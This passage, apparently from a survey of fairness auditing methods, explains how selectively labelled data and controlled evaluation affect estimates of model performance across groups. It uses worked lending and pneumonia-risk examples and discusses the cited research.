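A proxy outcome that the bank observes for everyone, such as default on a credit card, can also narrow the range. To use a proxy, Rambachan and colleagues assume that it matches the true outcome as often among rejected applicants as among approved ones. This assumption could fail if, for instance, the officer rejects people whose circumstances have changed since they got the card.

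### Differences between decision-makers

One loan officer may reject an applicant whom another might have approved. If the bank assigns applicants to officers at random, each officer's applicants have the same true default rate on average, so the outcomes of loans a lenient officer approves provide information about the people a strict one rejects. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assigned officer as an instrumental variable, which affects who gets a label but is unrelated to the outcome given X.

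Suppose a second officer sees another 1,000 such applicants and approves 95 per cent of those with secure jobs and 75 per cent of the rest. Of the 850 approved, 395 default, so the true default rate must lie between 39.5 and 54.5 per cent. With several officers, the bank can use the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, both of which come from the second officer in this example. Chen and colleagues prove that no narrower range follows from these assumptions alone.

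An exact answer requires the further assumption that the difference in the officers' leniency is unrelated to hidden information that affects the outcome. With two officers, the formula of Chen and colleagues divides the difference in defaults by the difference in approvals. In this example it gives (395 − 210)/(850 − 600) = 0.74, but the true value is 0.50. The second officer's extra approvals went mostly to people with insecure jobs, so the formula returns roughly their risk. If the second officer had instead approved 10 percentage points more of each kind of applicant, the formula would have given exactly 0.50.

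Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many applications. They tested both approaches on 10,459 real home-loan records with ten simulated decision-makers. The method based on bounds classified applicants more accurately than the exact one, even when the simulation satisfied the exact method's assumption. They suggest this is because the exact method has to estimate a ratio, which is often unstable.

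Both versions depend on how cases reach decision-makers. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, note that the doctor a patient sees may depend on location, insurance and work schedules, and that weekend hotline staff may take different kinds of calls. Some related methods also assume that a lenient decision-maker would approve everyone a strict one approves. Rambachan and colleagues consider this particularly unlikely when the decision-makers are people.

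### Expert consistency

Comparing decision-makers reveals little about cases that all of them reject. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model never sees what they would have done. Positivity fails for such cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose learning from the agreement itself:

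1. Fit a model that predicts the experts' decision from X.
2. Where the predicted chance of a label is very low, such as under 5 per cent, use the outcome that the experts' decision implies as the label.
3. Apply inverse probability weighting to the remaining labelled cases.

Their data covered 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and only those had a recorded outcome, which was whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years. The method did not change overall discrimination on the real data, probably because there were few referrals that a model could confidently predict the workers would dismiss. It worked much better on partly simulated data, but the researchers had constructed those labels so that confident dismissals were correct.

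The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. In their 2021 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may instead reflect shared errors or biases, and that the observed data alone aren't enough to tell which. If every loan officer wrongly distrusted applicants from one village, the method would train the model to repeat the error. It also doesn't correct for hidden information when experts disagree. The officer above approved 60 per cent of the applicants with a score of 0.5, so the method would add no labels for them.

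### Shadow variables and deliberate exploration

Statisticians sometimes correct for missing outcomes with a shadow variable, which predicts the outcome but has no effect on selection once the outcome and the other features are known. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in a German bank's records of 9,780 credit applications. The bank had accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. None of the recorded characteristics qualified, because the bank had already used those that predict default to select applicants. Even a valid shadow variable may be of little use if it predicts the outcome only weakly. In one of Bücker's simulations with 500 cases, a correction of this kind had a typical error of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for ignoring the missing outcomes.

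The bank can also obtain the missing labels by approving some applicants it would otherwise reject, much as a hospital can randomly withhold alerts. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) propose doing this for a small share of rejected applicants, and report that 2 to 5 per cent was enough in their experiments to diagnose the problem. They also found that accuracy was higher without these extra approvals, although a measure of the quality of rejections improved with them.

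If the bank approved a random 5 per cent of the 400 rejected applicants, it would make 20 loans and expect 14 or 15 defaults. The estimated default rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points for the rejected applicants, but only about 4 for all 1,000 applicants. Random approval requires no assumption about what the officer knew. The losses may be acceptable for small loans, but a judge could hardly release dangerous defendants at random.

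### Fairness among accepted cases

A fair score can look unfair when decisions use information the model lacks. Suppose the officer interviews applicants in the town but approves 60 per cent of those from the villages at random, without meeting them. Among approved applicants with a score of 0.5, 35 per cent default in the town and 50 per cent in the villages. Sufficiency therefore fails among approved applicants, even though the score is calibrated for all applicants in both places.

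Selection can also hide a gap between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves for three common fairness measures that a gap of zero among accepted people doesn't imply a gap of zero overall. Equality of opportunity here compares the share of creditworthy people whom the bank accepts in each group. Among accepted people that share is 100 per cent in every group, so the gap is always zero. If the bank accepts 90 of 100 creditworthy townspeople and 40 of 100 creditworthy villagers, the true gap is 50 percentage points, but the gap among accepted people is still zero.

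In a simulated lending market, Valdrighi and colleagues trained three algorithms to limit this gap, using data from accepted applicants only. The algorithms' true gaps were 0.30 to 0.41, about as large as the 0.38 of an algorithm that only maximised profit. One of the three had a gap of 0.05 when it was given everyone's true label. The researchers' own method predicts the missing labels and accepts some applicants with uncertain labels to improve those predictions. It had a gap of 0.03 without being given everyone's true label, but earned about a quarter less than the profit-maximising algorithm.

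Filling in missing labels adds an error to each group's estimated repayment rate, equal to the group's rejection rate times the predictor's average error on rejected applicants. If the predictor overstates repayment among rejected applicants by 10 points in both groups, and the bank rejects 60 per cent of villagers and 20 per cent of townspeople, the estimates are too high by 6 and 2 points, so the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by 4 points. Valdrighi and colleagues also assume that decisions depend only on recorded features and group, so their method does not correct for decisions based on what a loan officer learns in an interview.

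Bounds can show whether a measured gap between groups would remain if decisions used information the model lacks. Rambachan and colleagues analysed 372,346 loan applications to an Australian bank, about a third of which led to a loan. Assuming no hidden information, a credit score's mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the others, a difference of 24 per cent. The breakdown point was 1.69, meaning the gap could disappear only if the analysis allowed applicants without a loan to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar people who got one. However, both errors are surprisingly large. Only 2 per cent of borrowers defaulted, so predicting 0.02 for every borrower would give an error of about 0.02. The gap may therefore partly reflect a badly calibrated score.

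Sometimes two decision rules can be compared without assuming anything about the missing labels. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an alternative to an existing rule could be more accurate for both groups without widening the difference in their acceptance rates. They consider the case most favourable to the existing rule, in which it is right about every unlabelled person. Suppose that in each group the existing rule makes 30 errors among labelled people, the alternative makes 10, and the two rules disagree about 15 unlabelled people. Even if the alternative is wrong about all 15, it makes 25 errors in each group, fewer than the existing rule's 30.

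This is relevant to US employment law, where a selection practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. The method requires some labelled cases of both outcomes for every kind of applicant, so it can't assess applicants whom every decision-maker rejects. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied it to real data.

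## How controlled evaluation compares groups

A model whose predicted risks are all correct can still perform worse in one group than in another, even on test data that perfectly represent the target population. Suppose the hospital tests a model on random samples of 1,000 townspeople and 1,000 villagers, all with a cough. As at the X-ray clinic, the true risk of pneumonia is 10 per cent below age 75 and 50 per cent from 75 on, and 200 of the townspeople and 800 of the villagers are 75 or older. A model that predicts these two risks has an expected Brier score of 0.122 in the town and 0.218 in the villages. The villages' score is 79 per cent worse, and only adding new features to the model could improve it.

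The same thing happens in the covariate-shift simulation by Pfohl and colleagues. Both groups have the same risk at each value of the single feature, but the feature averages −2 in one group and 0 in the other. The expected log loss of a Bayes-optimal model is about 0.57 in the first group and 0.66 in the second.

A raw gap in performance doesn't prove that a model has a fault, although auditors often interpret it that way. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.742 for adults under 40 and 0.607 for those aged 60 or over, and describes the model as hardly better than chance for the older group. The model may be poor, or the recorded features may distinguish people with diabetes from those without it less clearly at older ages, in which case refitting the model would not close the gap.

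### The procedure

Controlled evaluation compares a group with the whole population after weighting the population to match the group on a control variable V. The version that Pfohl and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Choose V and a metric m, such as the squared error of each prediction.
2. Estimate P(A = a | V), the chance that a person with a given value of V belongs to group a. A classifier can do this if V has many possible values.
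3. Give everyone in the population, including the members of group a, the weight w = P(A = a | V).
4. Compute the weighted average of the metric, M_a = Σwᵢmᵢ / Σwᵢ.
5. Subtract it from the group's own average: T_a = E[m | A = a] − M_a.

By Bayes' rule, P(V) P(A = a | V) is proportional to P(V | A = a), so weighting the population by P(A = a | V) gives it the group's distribution of V. With age as the control variable, the weights for the villages are as follows.

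| Age | Villagers | Townspeople | Weight | Weighted count | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 200 | 800 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.09 |
| 75 or older | 800 | 200 | 0.8 | 800 | 0.25 |

M_a = (200 × 0.09 + 800 × 0.25)/1,000 = 0.218, which is the same as the villages' own score. T_a is therefore 0, which means age explains the whole gap.

Now suppose damp housing raises the risk of younger villagers to 20 per cent, and younger townspeople have a risk of 7.5 per cent. The average for younger people is still 10 per cent, so a group-blind model still predicts 0.1 for all of them. Younger villagers' expected Brier score rises to 0.17, which raises the villages' score to 0.234. M_a remains 0.218, so T_a is 0.016. Age no longer explains the whole gap, because villagers and townspeople of the same age have different risks.

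### What each control variable tests

If scores and outcomes are jointly independent of the group once V is known, written {R, Y} ⊥ A | V, then T_a is zero for any metric that depends only on R and Y. A value of T_a too far from zero to be chance is evidence against that independence. The condition becomes simpler for three common choices of V:

- With V = X and a group-blind model, the score is fixed once X is known, so the condition reduces to Y ⊥ A | X. The test then concerns the data and not the quality of the model.
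- With V = Y, it reduces to R ⊥ A | Y, which is separation.
- With V = R, it reduces to Y ⊥ A | R, which is sufficiency.

The link between V = R and sufficiency follows from writing out the averages. At a score of r, the average of the metric is m(r, 0) plus the outcome's frequency times m(r, 1) − m(r, 0). The group and the weighted population have the same distribution of scores, so everything cancels except the difference in outcome frequency:

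T_a = Σ P(R = r | A = a) × [P(Y = 1 | r, a) − P(Y = 1 | r)] × [m(r, 1) − m(r, 0)]

Under sufficiency, the first square bracket is zero at every score, so T_a is zero. But T_a can also be zero when sufficiency is violated. For the Brier score, the second bracket is 1 − 2r, which is positive for scores below 0.5 and negative for scores above it, so violations at different scores can cancel. A violation at a score of 0.5 has no effect on T_a. If damp housing had raised the risk of older villagers, who score 0.5, their squared error would have stayed at 0.25 and T_a at 0. Auditors should therefore use more than one metric. For instance, they could add the average of Y − R, for which the second bracket is always 1.

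Pfohl and colleagues work out which control variables are certain to bring T_a to zero in large samples.

| Difference between groups | Model | Sufficient control variables |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Bayes-optimal, group-blind or group-aware | X or R |
| Covariate shift | Group-blind, however badly fitted | X |
| Label shift | Group-blind, however badly fitted | Y |
| Label shift | Bayes-optimal, group-aware | R |
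| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | Group-blind | None |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | Bayes-optimal, group-aware | R |
| Any | Group-aware, badly fitted | None |

The score is sufficient for every group-aware Bayes-optimal model, because such a model satisfies sufficiency. In the damp-housing example, a group-aware model predicts a risk of 0.2 for younger villagers and 0.075 for younger townspeople. T_a is 0 when the hospital controls for the score and 0.0145 when it controls for age. The 0.0145 arises because outcomes are harder to predict at a risk of 20 per cent than at 7.5 per cent, not because of a fault in the model, whose predictions are all correct.

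### Other ways to weight

The hospital could instead weight the villagers to match the whole district, with weights of 1/P(A = a | V), or to match the town, with weights of P(A = a′ | V)/P(A = a | V), where a′ is the town. Pfohl and colleagues warn that both methods can give unstable estimates when P(A = a | V) is small.

A fourth approach comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They compare two populations on a shared distribution, which is concentrated on values that are common in both. If p(v) and q(v) are the frequencies of v in the two populations, the shared distribution is proportional to p(v)q(v)/(p(v) + q(v)). To reach it, they train a classifier to tell the populations apart. If π is the estimated chance that a case comes from the second population, and α is that population's share of the pooled data, the weights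 are

- π/((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)) for cases from the first population
- (1 − π)/((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)) for cases from the second

These weights can't exceed 1/(1 − α) and 1/α, respectively. Cases that the classifier confidently assigns to their own population get almost no weight.

To compare the precision of the four schemes, suppose that 10 of the 1,000 villagers and 500 of the 1,000 townspeople are under 75.

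| Weights | Cases weighted | Made to match | Weight of a younger person relative to an older one | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A = a given V) | All 2,000 residents | Villages | 0.03 | 1,520 |
| Inverse | 1,000 villagers | District | 34 | 142 |
| Ratio | 1,000 villagers | Town | 99 | 40 |
| Shared overlap | 1,000 villagers | Shared distribution | 2.9 | 966 |
| Shared overlap | 1,000 townspeople | Shared distribution | 0.03 | 530 |

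With inverse or ratio weights, ten younger villagers largely determine the result. The weights that Pfohl and colleagues use avoid this because they are never above 1. They also add up to the number of people in the group, so the effective sample size is at least that number. The group's own average is therefore usually less precise than M_a, and no weighting scheme can make it more precise.

The drawback of this stability is that T_a understates the difference between the groups, because M_a includes the group's own members. For two groups of equal size, T_a equals the difference on the shared distribution multiplied by c = Σ p(v)q(v)/(p(v) + q(v)), which is never more than a half. In the damp-housing example, the shared distribution is half younger and half older people, and on it the Brier score is 0.16 in the town and 0.21 in the villages. Multiplying the difference of 0.05 by c, which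 is 0.32, gives the T_a of 0.016 found earlier. T_a is therefore suitable for testing whether a gap remains, but it is a poor measure of its size.

Cai and colleagues' method splits the raw gap between groups into three parts. The group-blind model's Brier score is 0.106 in the town and 0.234 in the villages, a gap of 0.128.

| Step | Brier score | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| From the town to the shared age mix | 0.106 to 0.160 | 0.054, due to age |
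| From townspeople to villagers of the same ages | 0.160 to 0.210 | 0.050, due to different risks |
| From the shared age mix to the villages | 0.210 to 0.234 | 0.024, due to age |

Cai and colleagues used this method to choose between ways of fixing a model. They trained it on West Virginia census records to predict employment, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70 per cent in West Virginia and 61 per cent in Maryland. They attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1, to a change in the relationship between the features and employment, and only 0.8 and 1.4 points to differences in the features. This suggested that a variable was missing, and a model that included education reached 70 per cent accuracy in Maryland.

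Their approach handles only two populations at a time and requires some overlap between them. The metric must also be an average over individual cases, which excludes F1. But they derive standard errors that account for error in the estimated weights. Pfohl and colleagues resample the test cases 10,000 times to get confidence intervals, but keep each case's weight fixed, so their intervals leave out that source of error.

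### Results in simulated data

Pfohl and colleagues tested the procedure in seven simulated settings without selection. These covered the four simple kinds of group difference, a complex shift in each causal direction, and a case in which the feature almost identifies the group. They used the same type of model and sample sizes as in their selection simulation.

The results generally agreed with the theory. For group-blind models, controlling for X removed the difference in log loss only under covariate shift and in the setting where the feature identified the group. Controlling for Y generally removed the difference only for group-blind models under label shift. With R controlled, T_a was statistically indistinguishable from zero where the scores satisfied calibration and sufficiency, and differed from zero elsewhere. The weights of Cai and colleagues led to largely the same conclusions,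 as expected from the link between the two methods.

In the setting where X identifies the group, a gap of zero can be misleading. The feature averages −2 in one group and 2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign identifies the group in about 98 per cent of cases. The outcome becomes more likely as X rises in one group and less likely in the other. Yet controlling for X leaves no gap, because the weights are close to 1 for the group's own members and close to 0 for everyone else. M_a then compares the group with itself, so T_a would be near zero for any model, even a bad one.

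### Results in census data

Pfohl and colleagues also ran the procedure on Californian records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance.

| Group | Income task: people | Earning over $50,000 | Insurance task: people | Publicly insured |
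|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50% | 236,842 | 30% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20% | 317,534 | 39% |
| Asian | 151,163 | 45% | 104,642 | 29% |
| Black | 40,764 | 33% | 41,090 | 51% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37% | 20,734 | 32% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30% | 8,590 | 40% |

"Other" combines American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, who make up about 1 per cent of each data set.

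In the income task, the covariates explained much of the difference in performance between each group and the population, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved its predictions only slightly. In the insurance task, the covariates generally did not explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. The two results in each task support each other because both depend on whether group membership carries information about the outcome beyond the covariates.

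The income result has another possible explanation. The covariates in that task include place of birth, which reveals a good deal about a person's race or ethnicity, so some of the weighted comparisons may have nearly compared a group with itself. The insurance task records only whether a person was born in the country, instead of place of birth. The income result also concerns gaps in the model's performance, so it doesn't mean that education, occupation and the other covariates account for the gaps in income.

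After controlling for the score, Pfohl and colleagues found that the group-blind models violated sufficiency for "Other" in the income task and for nearly every group in the insurance task. Calibration errors were small in both tasks. In the income task, training a separate model for each group reduced the violation for "Other", but adding the group as a feature did not. They suggest a single model may fit this group poorly because it has so few members. They did not apply the survey's weights, so the figures may not represent California's population.

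### A badly fitted model can pass

Suppose the hospital's model correctly predicts a risk of 0.1 for younger patients but predicts only 0.2 for older ones, whose true risk is 0.5 in both places. Its average prediction is 24 percentage points too low in the villages and 6 points too low in the town. The expected Brier score is 0.29 in the villages and 0.14 in the town, but T_a is zero when the hospital controls for age, because older people get equally bad predictions wherever they live. Controlling for the score doesn't reveal the error either, because half of the people who score 0.2 have pneumonia in each place, so sufficiency holds.

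Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but say they study Bayes-optimal models to show that raw gaps are hard to interpret even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. They recommend using controlled evaluation alongside ordinary comparisons between groups, and leave it to future work to separate the effects of limited data from differences that would remain in an optimal model. In the example, a calibration plot for each group would reveal the fault. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, proposes an algorithm that searches for subgroups with unusual performance and splits each disparity into systematic bias and variance. This could help distinguish predictions that are wrong on average from outcomes that are hard to predict.

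### Small groups leave the test weak

With 1,000 people from each place, the T_a of 0.016 in the damp-housing example has a standard error of about 0.004, so the hospital would probably detect it. With 100 from each place, the standard error is 0.012, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit that finds no disparity can mean that none exists, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and that the printed result looks the same in each case.

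The precision of a sensitivity estimate for a group depends on how many people in the group have the outcome. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares sensitivity by race in one data set using 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in another. If sensitivity is near 50 per cent in both, the difference between them has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Verdicts based on so few cases change easily. When the researchers ran the same models under different numerical settings, 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval included the threshold changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

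Testing more people overall helps only if enough of them belong to the group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that is allowed to fail in at most 5 per cent of cases. It fails in 15 per cent of cases in a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of the population, and in 2 per cent elsewhere. The system passes an audit of 400 random cases 85 per cent of the time. Guaranteeing the limit for the subgroup itself would take 31,200 cases, about 312 of them from the subgroup.

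In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) recommends calculating the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in each group. Gaps below that size fall in a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to reject the assumption of fairness. He uses standard large-sample tests for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. The simulations in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) support this caution about small groups, since the usual large-sample confidence intervals missed the true value too often in them.

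*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a disparity that exceeds its margin of error. This avoids false alarms, but a group's score, T_a, is zero whenever its confidence interval includes zero. A tiny group with a serious problem can therefore get the same score as a large group with none. Auditors who report T_a should also report each group's confidence interval so that readers can distinguish the two cases.

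### The choice of V depends on causal assumptions

The hospital can tell from its records that controlling for age removes the gap between town and villages, but not whether age is an acceptable reason for the gap. Chest X-rays are a realistic example. Radiologists prefer to judge heart size from images taken from back to front, because images taken from front to back magnify the heart. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts. It found 59 per cent of cases in back-to-front images and 46 per cent in front-to-back images. Suppose a hospital took front-to-back images more often for villagers. Controlling for image type would remove the part of the gap this caused, even if the hospital could have given villagers back-to-front images instead.

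The relevant variable may also be missing from the records, so Bissoto and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to look for unrecorded groups. Across the 15 groups it found, the prevalence of enlarged hearts ranged from 8 to 61 per cent and sensitivity from 10 to 98 per cent. Sensitivity is measured only among people with the condition, so differences in prevalence alone can't explain its range. But the algorithm formed the groups partly from the model's predictions, so some of the spread is expected. In the group with 98 per cent sensitivity, the model labelled nearly everyone positive, and its specificity was only 2 per cent.

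A diagnostic may fail without warning if it is given the wrong variables. Roy and colleagues tested a different diagnostic that checks whether a disparity comes from features that stand in for group membership. With the right features, it correctly classified all 144 cases in synthetic data. With the wrong ones, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was responsible for the disparity, and nothing in the output indicated the failure.

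Pfohl and colleagues reply that auditors should choose V from knowledge of how the data arose. They add that the procedure is still useful when the causal graph is unknown, because T_a tests conditional independence whatever the causes. An auditor can use it to check whether covariate shift is plausible or whether sufficiency holds. This is a good defence of the test, but it doesn't justify using V to excuse a gap.

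### Do raw gaps matter anyway?

Some researchers count any difference in performance between groups as bias, whatever explains it. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define bias this way and examine how often models wrongly label ill patients healthy. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) similarly argues that a facial recognition system must perform consistently and equitably in all relevant populations. More careful statistics don't resolve whether an explainable difference should count as bias, since an auditor can also apply them to the unadjusted difference, as *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does.

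The chest X-ray findings drew two published objections. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) questioned whether the data could support the conclusion. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) called for adjusting for confounders.

A later study shows why such adjustment matters. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the share of ill patients a model labelled healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. It also reports that groups with fewer of these errors tended to have more of their healthy patients labelled ill. A well-calibrated score with a single threshold can produce the same pattern if illness is more common in some groups than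 in others, so the raw error rates can't show whether a flaw in the model caused the differences.

The raw gap still matters to the people it affects. An ill patient whom a model labels healthy may go untreated, whether or not age explains the error. Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where predicting as accurately as possible for each group serves fairness, and they say this should not be assumed. They also say fairness depends on what happens when people use a model, rather than being a property of the model itself.

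Auditors can report group differences both with and without controls. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes an evaluation of software that helps decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment. Anterior compared error rates by sex, age and socioeconomic status, first without adjustment and then controlling for the medical protocol that applied to each case. The differences were within the company's tolerance of 5 percentage points in both comparisons.

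When the two comparisons disagree, the difference can suggest how to improve the model. In the opening example, the raw gap shows that predictions are less accurate for villagers, but the T_a of zero shows that they are no less accurate for villagers than for townspeople of the same age. Refitting the model for the villages would therefore not help. The hospital would need a feature that better predicts pneumonia in older patients, wherever they live.

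## What can be detected, and with what data

In the previous section, the hospital could test its model on random samples of townspeople and villagers. But many evaluators have only the selected records, or those records plus unlabelled data or published statistics about the target population. The data they have determine which kinds of selection they can detect.

### Selected data only

In the phone survey described earlier, the true risk of pneumonia was 50 per cent for both townspeople and villagers, but illness kept many people from answering, so only 38 per cent of the townspeople and 24 per cent of the villagers who answered had had it. In a second district, by comparison, the true risks are 38 per cent for townspeople and 24 per cent for villagers, and exactly half of each group answers.

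| | First district: residents | Answered | Second district: residents | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, pneumonia | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Town, no pneumonia | 500 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Villages, pneumonia | 500 | 125 | 250 | 125 |
| Villages, no pneumonia | 500 | 400 | 800 | 400 |

The answers are identical, so no calculation based on them can tell the two districts apart.

The same construction shows that any data set is consistent with every selection rule whose values lie between some positive minimum and 1. Let p(x, a, y) be the distribution of the selected data, and let s(x, a, y) be any such rule. If each kind of case has a population frequency proportional to p/s, selecting by s multiplies each frequency by s, which gives back p. One such rule gives all cases the same chance of selection, and under that rule the population has the same distribution as the sample.

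A test on selected data therefore raises an alarm equally often whether the population matches the sample or the sample was selected on the outcome. If its false alarm rate is 5 per cent, it detects selection on the outcome only 5 per cent of the time.

A model that uses group membership and is fitted to some of a survey's answers passes every test of calibration and sufficiency on other answers from the same survey. When the hospital controls for the score, T_a, the gap that remains in a controlled evaluation, is zero.

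Controlling for X can give a false result. Everyone in the example has the same features, so controlling for X just compares each place with all respondents. A group-blind model predicts 0.32 for everyone. With Y − R as the metric, T_a is 0.07 for the town and −0.08 for the villages, and the second figure is more than five standard errors from zero. An auditor would conclude that villagers have a lower risk than townspeople with the same features, which is true in the second district but false in the first.

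Selection can also hide a real difference. If the villagers' true risk were 67 per cent, pneumonia would have occurred in 38 per cent of those who answered, the same as in the town, and T_a would be zero. Pfohl and colleagues warn that under selection, ordinary comparisons between groups and tests of conditional independence may both be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about the selection mechanism.

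With such assumptions, selected data can answer some questions. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds in one population also satisfies it in another if the populations differ in how common the outcome is within each group, but not in the distribution of features among people with the same outcome and group. Selection on Y and A alone produces this kind of difference, so a hospital willing to assume that mechanism could compare error rates between groups using only the phone answers.

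Otherwise, detecting selection requires outside data. Early analyses of the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study, suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected against heart disease and stroke, but the study's randomised trial found an increased risk. In *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025) attribute the discrepancy to selective enrolment, because women who had an adverse event soon after starting treatment did not enter the treated group. Their method for distinguishing selection from confounding begins by comparing an observational study with a trial.

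### Unlabelled data from the target population

A hospital may know the features of everyone in the target population but not their outcomes. Comparing these features with those of the patients in its records can show that selection was not random. At the X-ray clinic, for example, 10 per cent of patients were 75 or older, compared with 50 per cent of residents. But the comparison doesn't show which variables affected selection.

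Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled records, half of them from patients with pneumonia, and fever is the only feature. Ninety per cent of the patients with pneumonia have a fever, as do 30 per cent of the others. So 60 per cent of the patients in the records have a fever, compared with 36 per cent of district residents with a cough. This difference could arise if either fever or pneumonia made people more likely to enter the records.

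| In the district | If selection depended on fever | If selection depended on pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of pneumonia | 35% | 10% |
| Risk with a fever | 75% | 25% |
| Risk without a fever | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Accuracy of predicting pneumonia from fever | 83% | 72% |

Both columns fit the records and the district's fever rate exactly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Labelled source data, unlabelled target data and assumptions about the shift determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target only if they also determine P(Y | X) there. So no method of estimating accuracy from these data can be right under every kind of shift.

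Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the model's error rate on the source data. The share of target cases below that threshold is then the estimated error on the target data. The method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on image and language benchmarks. But it would give the same estimate for both columns of the table, and they acknowledge that it must fail under some shifts.

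*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that P(Y | X) has not changed. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) also considers an intermediate case called sparse joint shift, in which the outcome and a few features can change together, but the distribution of the other features given the outcome and those few stays the same. This is still an assumption, but it allows more kinds of selection than a fixed P(Y | X) does.

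### Estimating prevalence from unlabelled data

Label-shift methods assume that P(X | Y) is the same in the records and the district, as in the second column. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) identifies two main approaches.

The confusion-matrix approach uses a classifier's error rates. Let t be the share of people with the outcome whom it flags, f the share of people without the outcome whom it flags, and q the share of everyone in the target whom it flags. If π is the prevalence in the target, then q = πt + (1 − π)f, so

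π = (q − f)/(t − f)

If the classifier flags everyone with a fever, the estimated prevalence is (0.36 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10. The hospital can then use this estimate for prior correction. With a selection ratio of 9, the correction reduces the predicted risk for patients with a fever from 75 to 25 per cent.

The second approach, expectation-maximisation, uses the model's scores:

1. Start with the prevalence in the records, here 50 per cent.
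2. Correct every target case's score for the current estimate of the prevalence.
3. Take the average corrected score as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, the estimates are 35, 27 and 22 per cent after the first three rounds, and they settle at 10 per cent. The first estimate is the answer for selection on fever, because no correction has yet taken effect. Zhang reports that a variant that updates the prevalence incrementally was more accurate than expectation-maximisation on two image data sets.

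The estimated prevalence is less precise than q, because any error in q is divided by t − f, which is 0.6 here. With 1,000 unlabelled people, the estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the classifier barely separated the two outcomes, t − f would be close to zero and the estimate would be much less precise.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If only 20 per cent of residents had a fever, the formula would give a prevalence of −17 per cent, which is impossible. With more features, there are more ways to detect a violation, because under label shift the target's feature distribution must be a mixture of the distributions for people with and without the outcome. The assumption that P(Y | X) is stable can't be checked this way, because it is compatible with any distribution of X.

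Asiaee and Aryan apply label-shift methods separately within each group, which is appropriate when selection depends on Y and A. Suppose the call list for the phone survey recorded who had a fever, and the rates of fever among people with pneumonia and among people without it were the same as in the previous example. In each place, 60 per cent of the people on the list have a fever, so the estimated prevalence is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50 in both, and the false difference between town and villages disappears. But if fever and place had determined who answered, the same data would imply a prevalence of 42 per cent in the town and 31 per cent in the villages.

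### Covariate shift with selectively observed labels

A model may move to a hospital with different patients after being developed at one that recorded outcomes only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. Ulichney and Coston estimate the model's average loss at the new hospital before anyone uses it there. They make two assumptions that the evaluator can't test with the available data:

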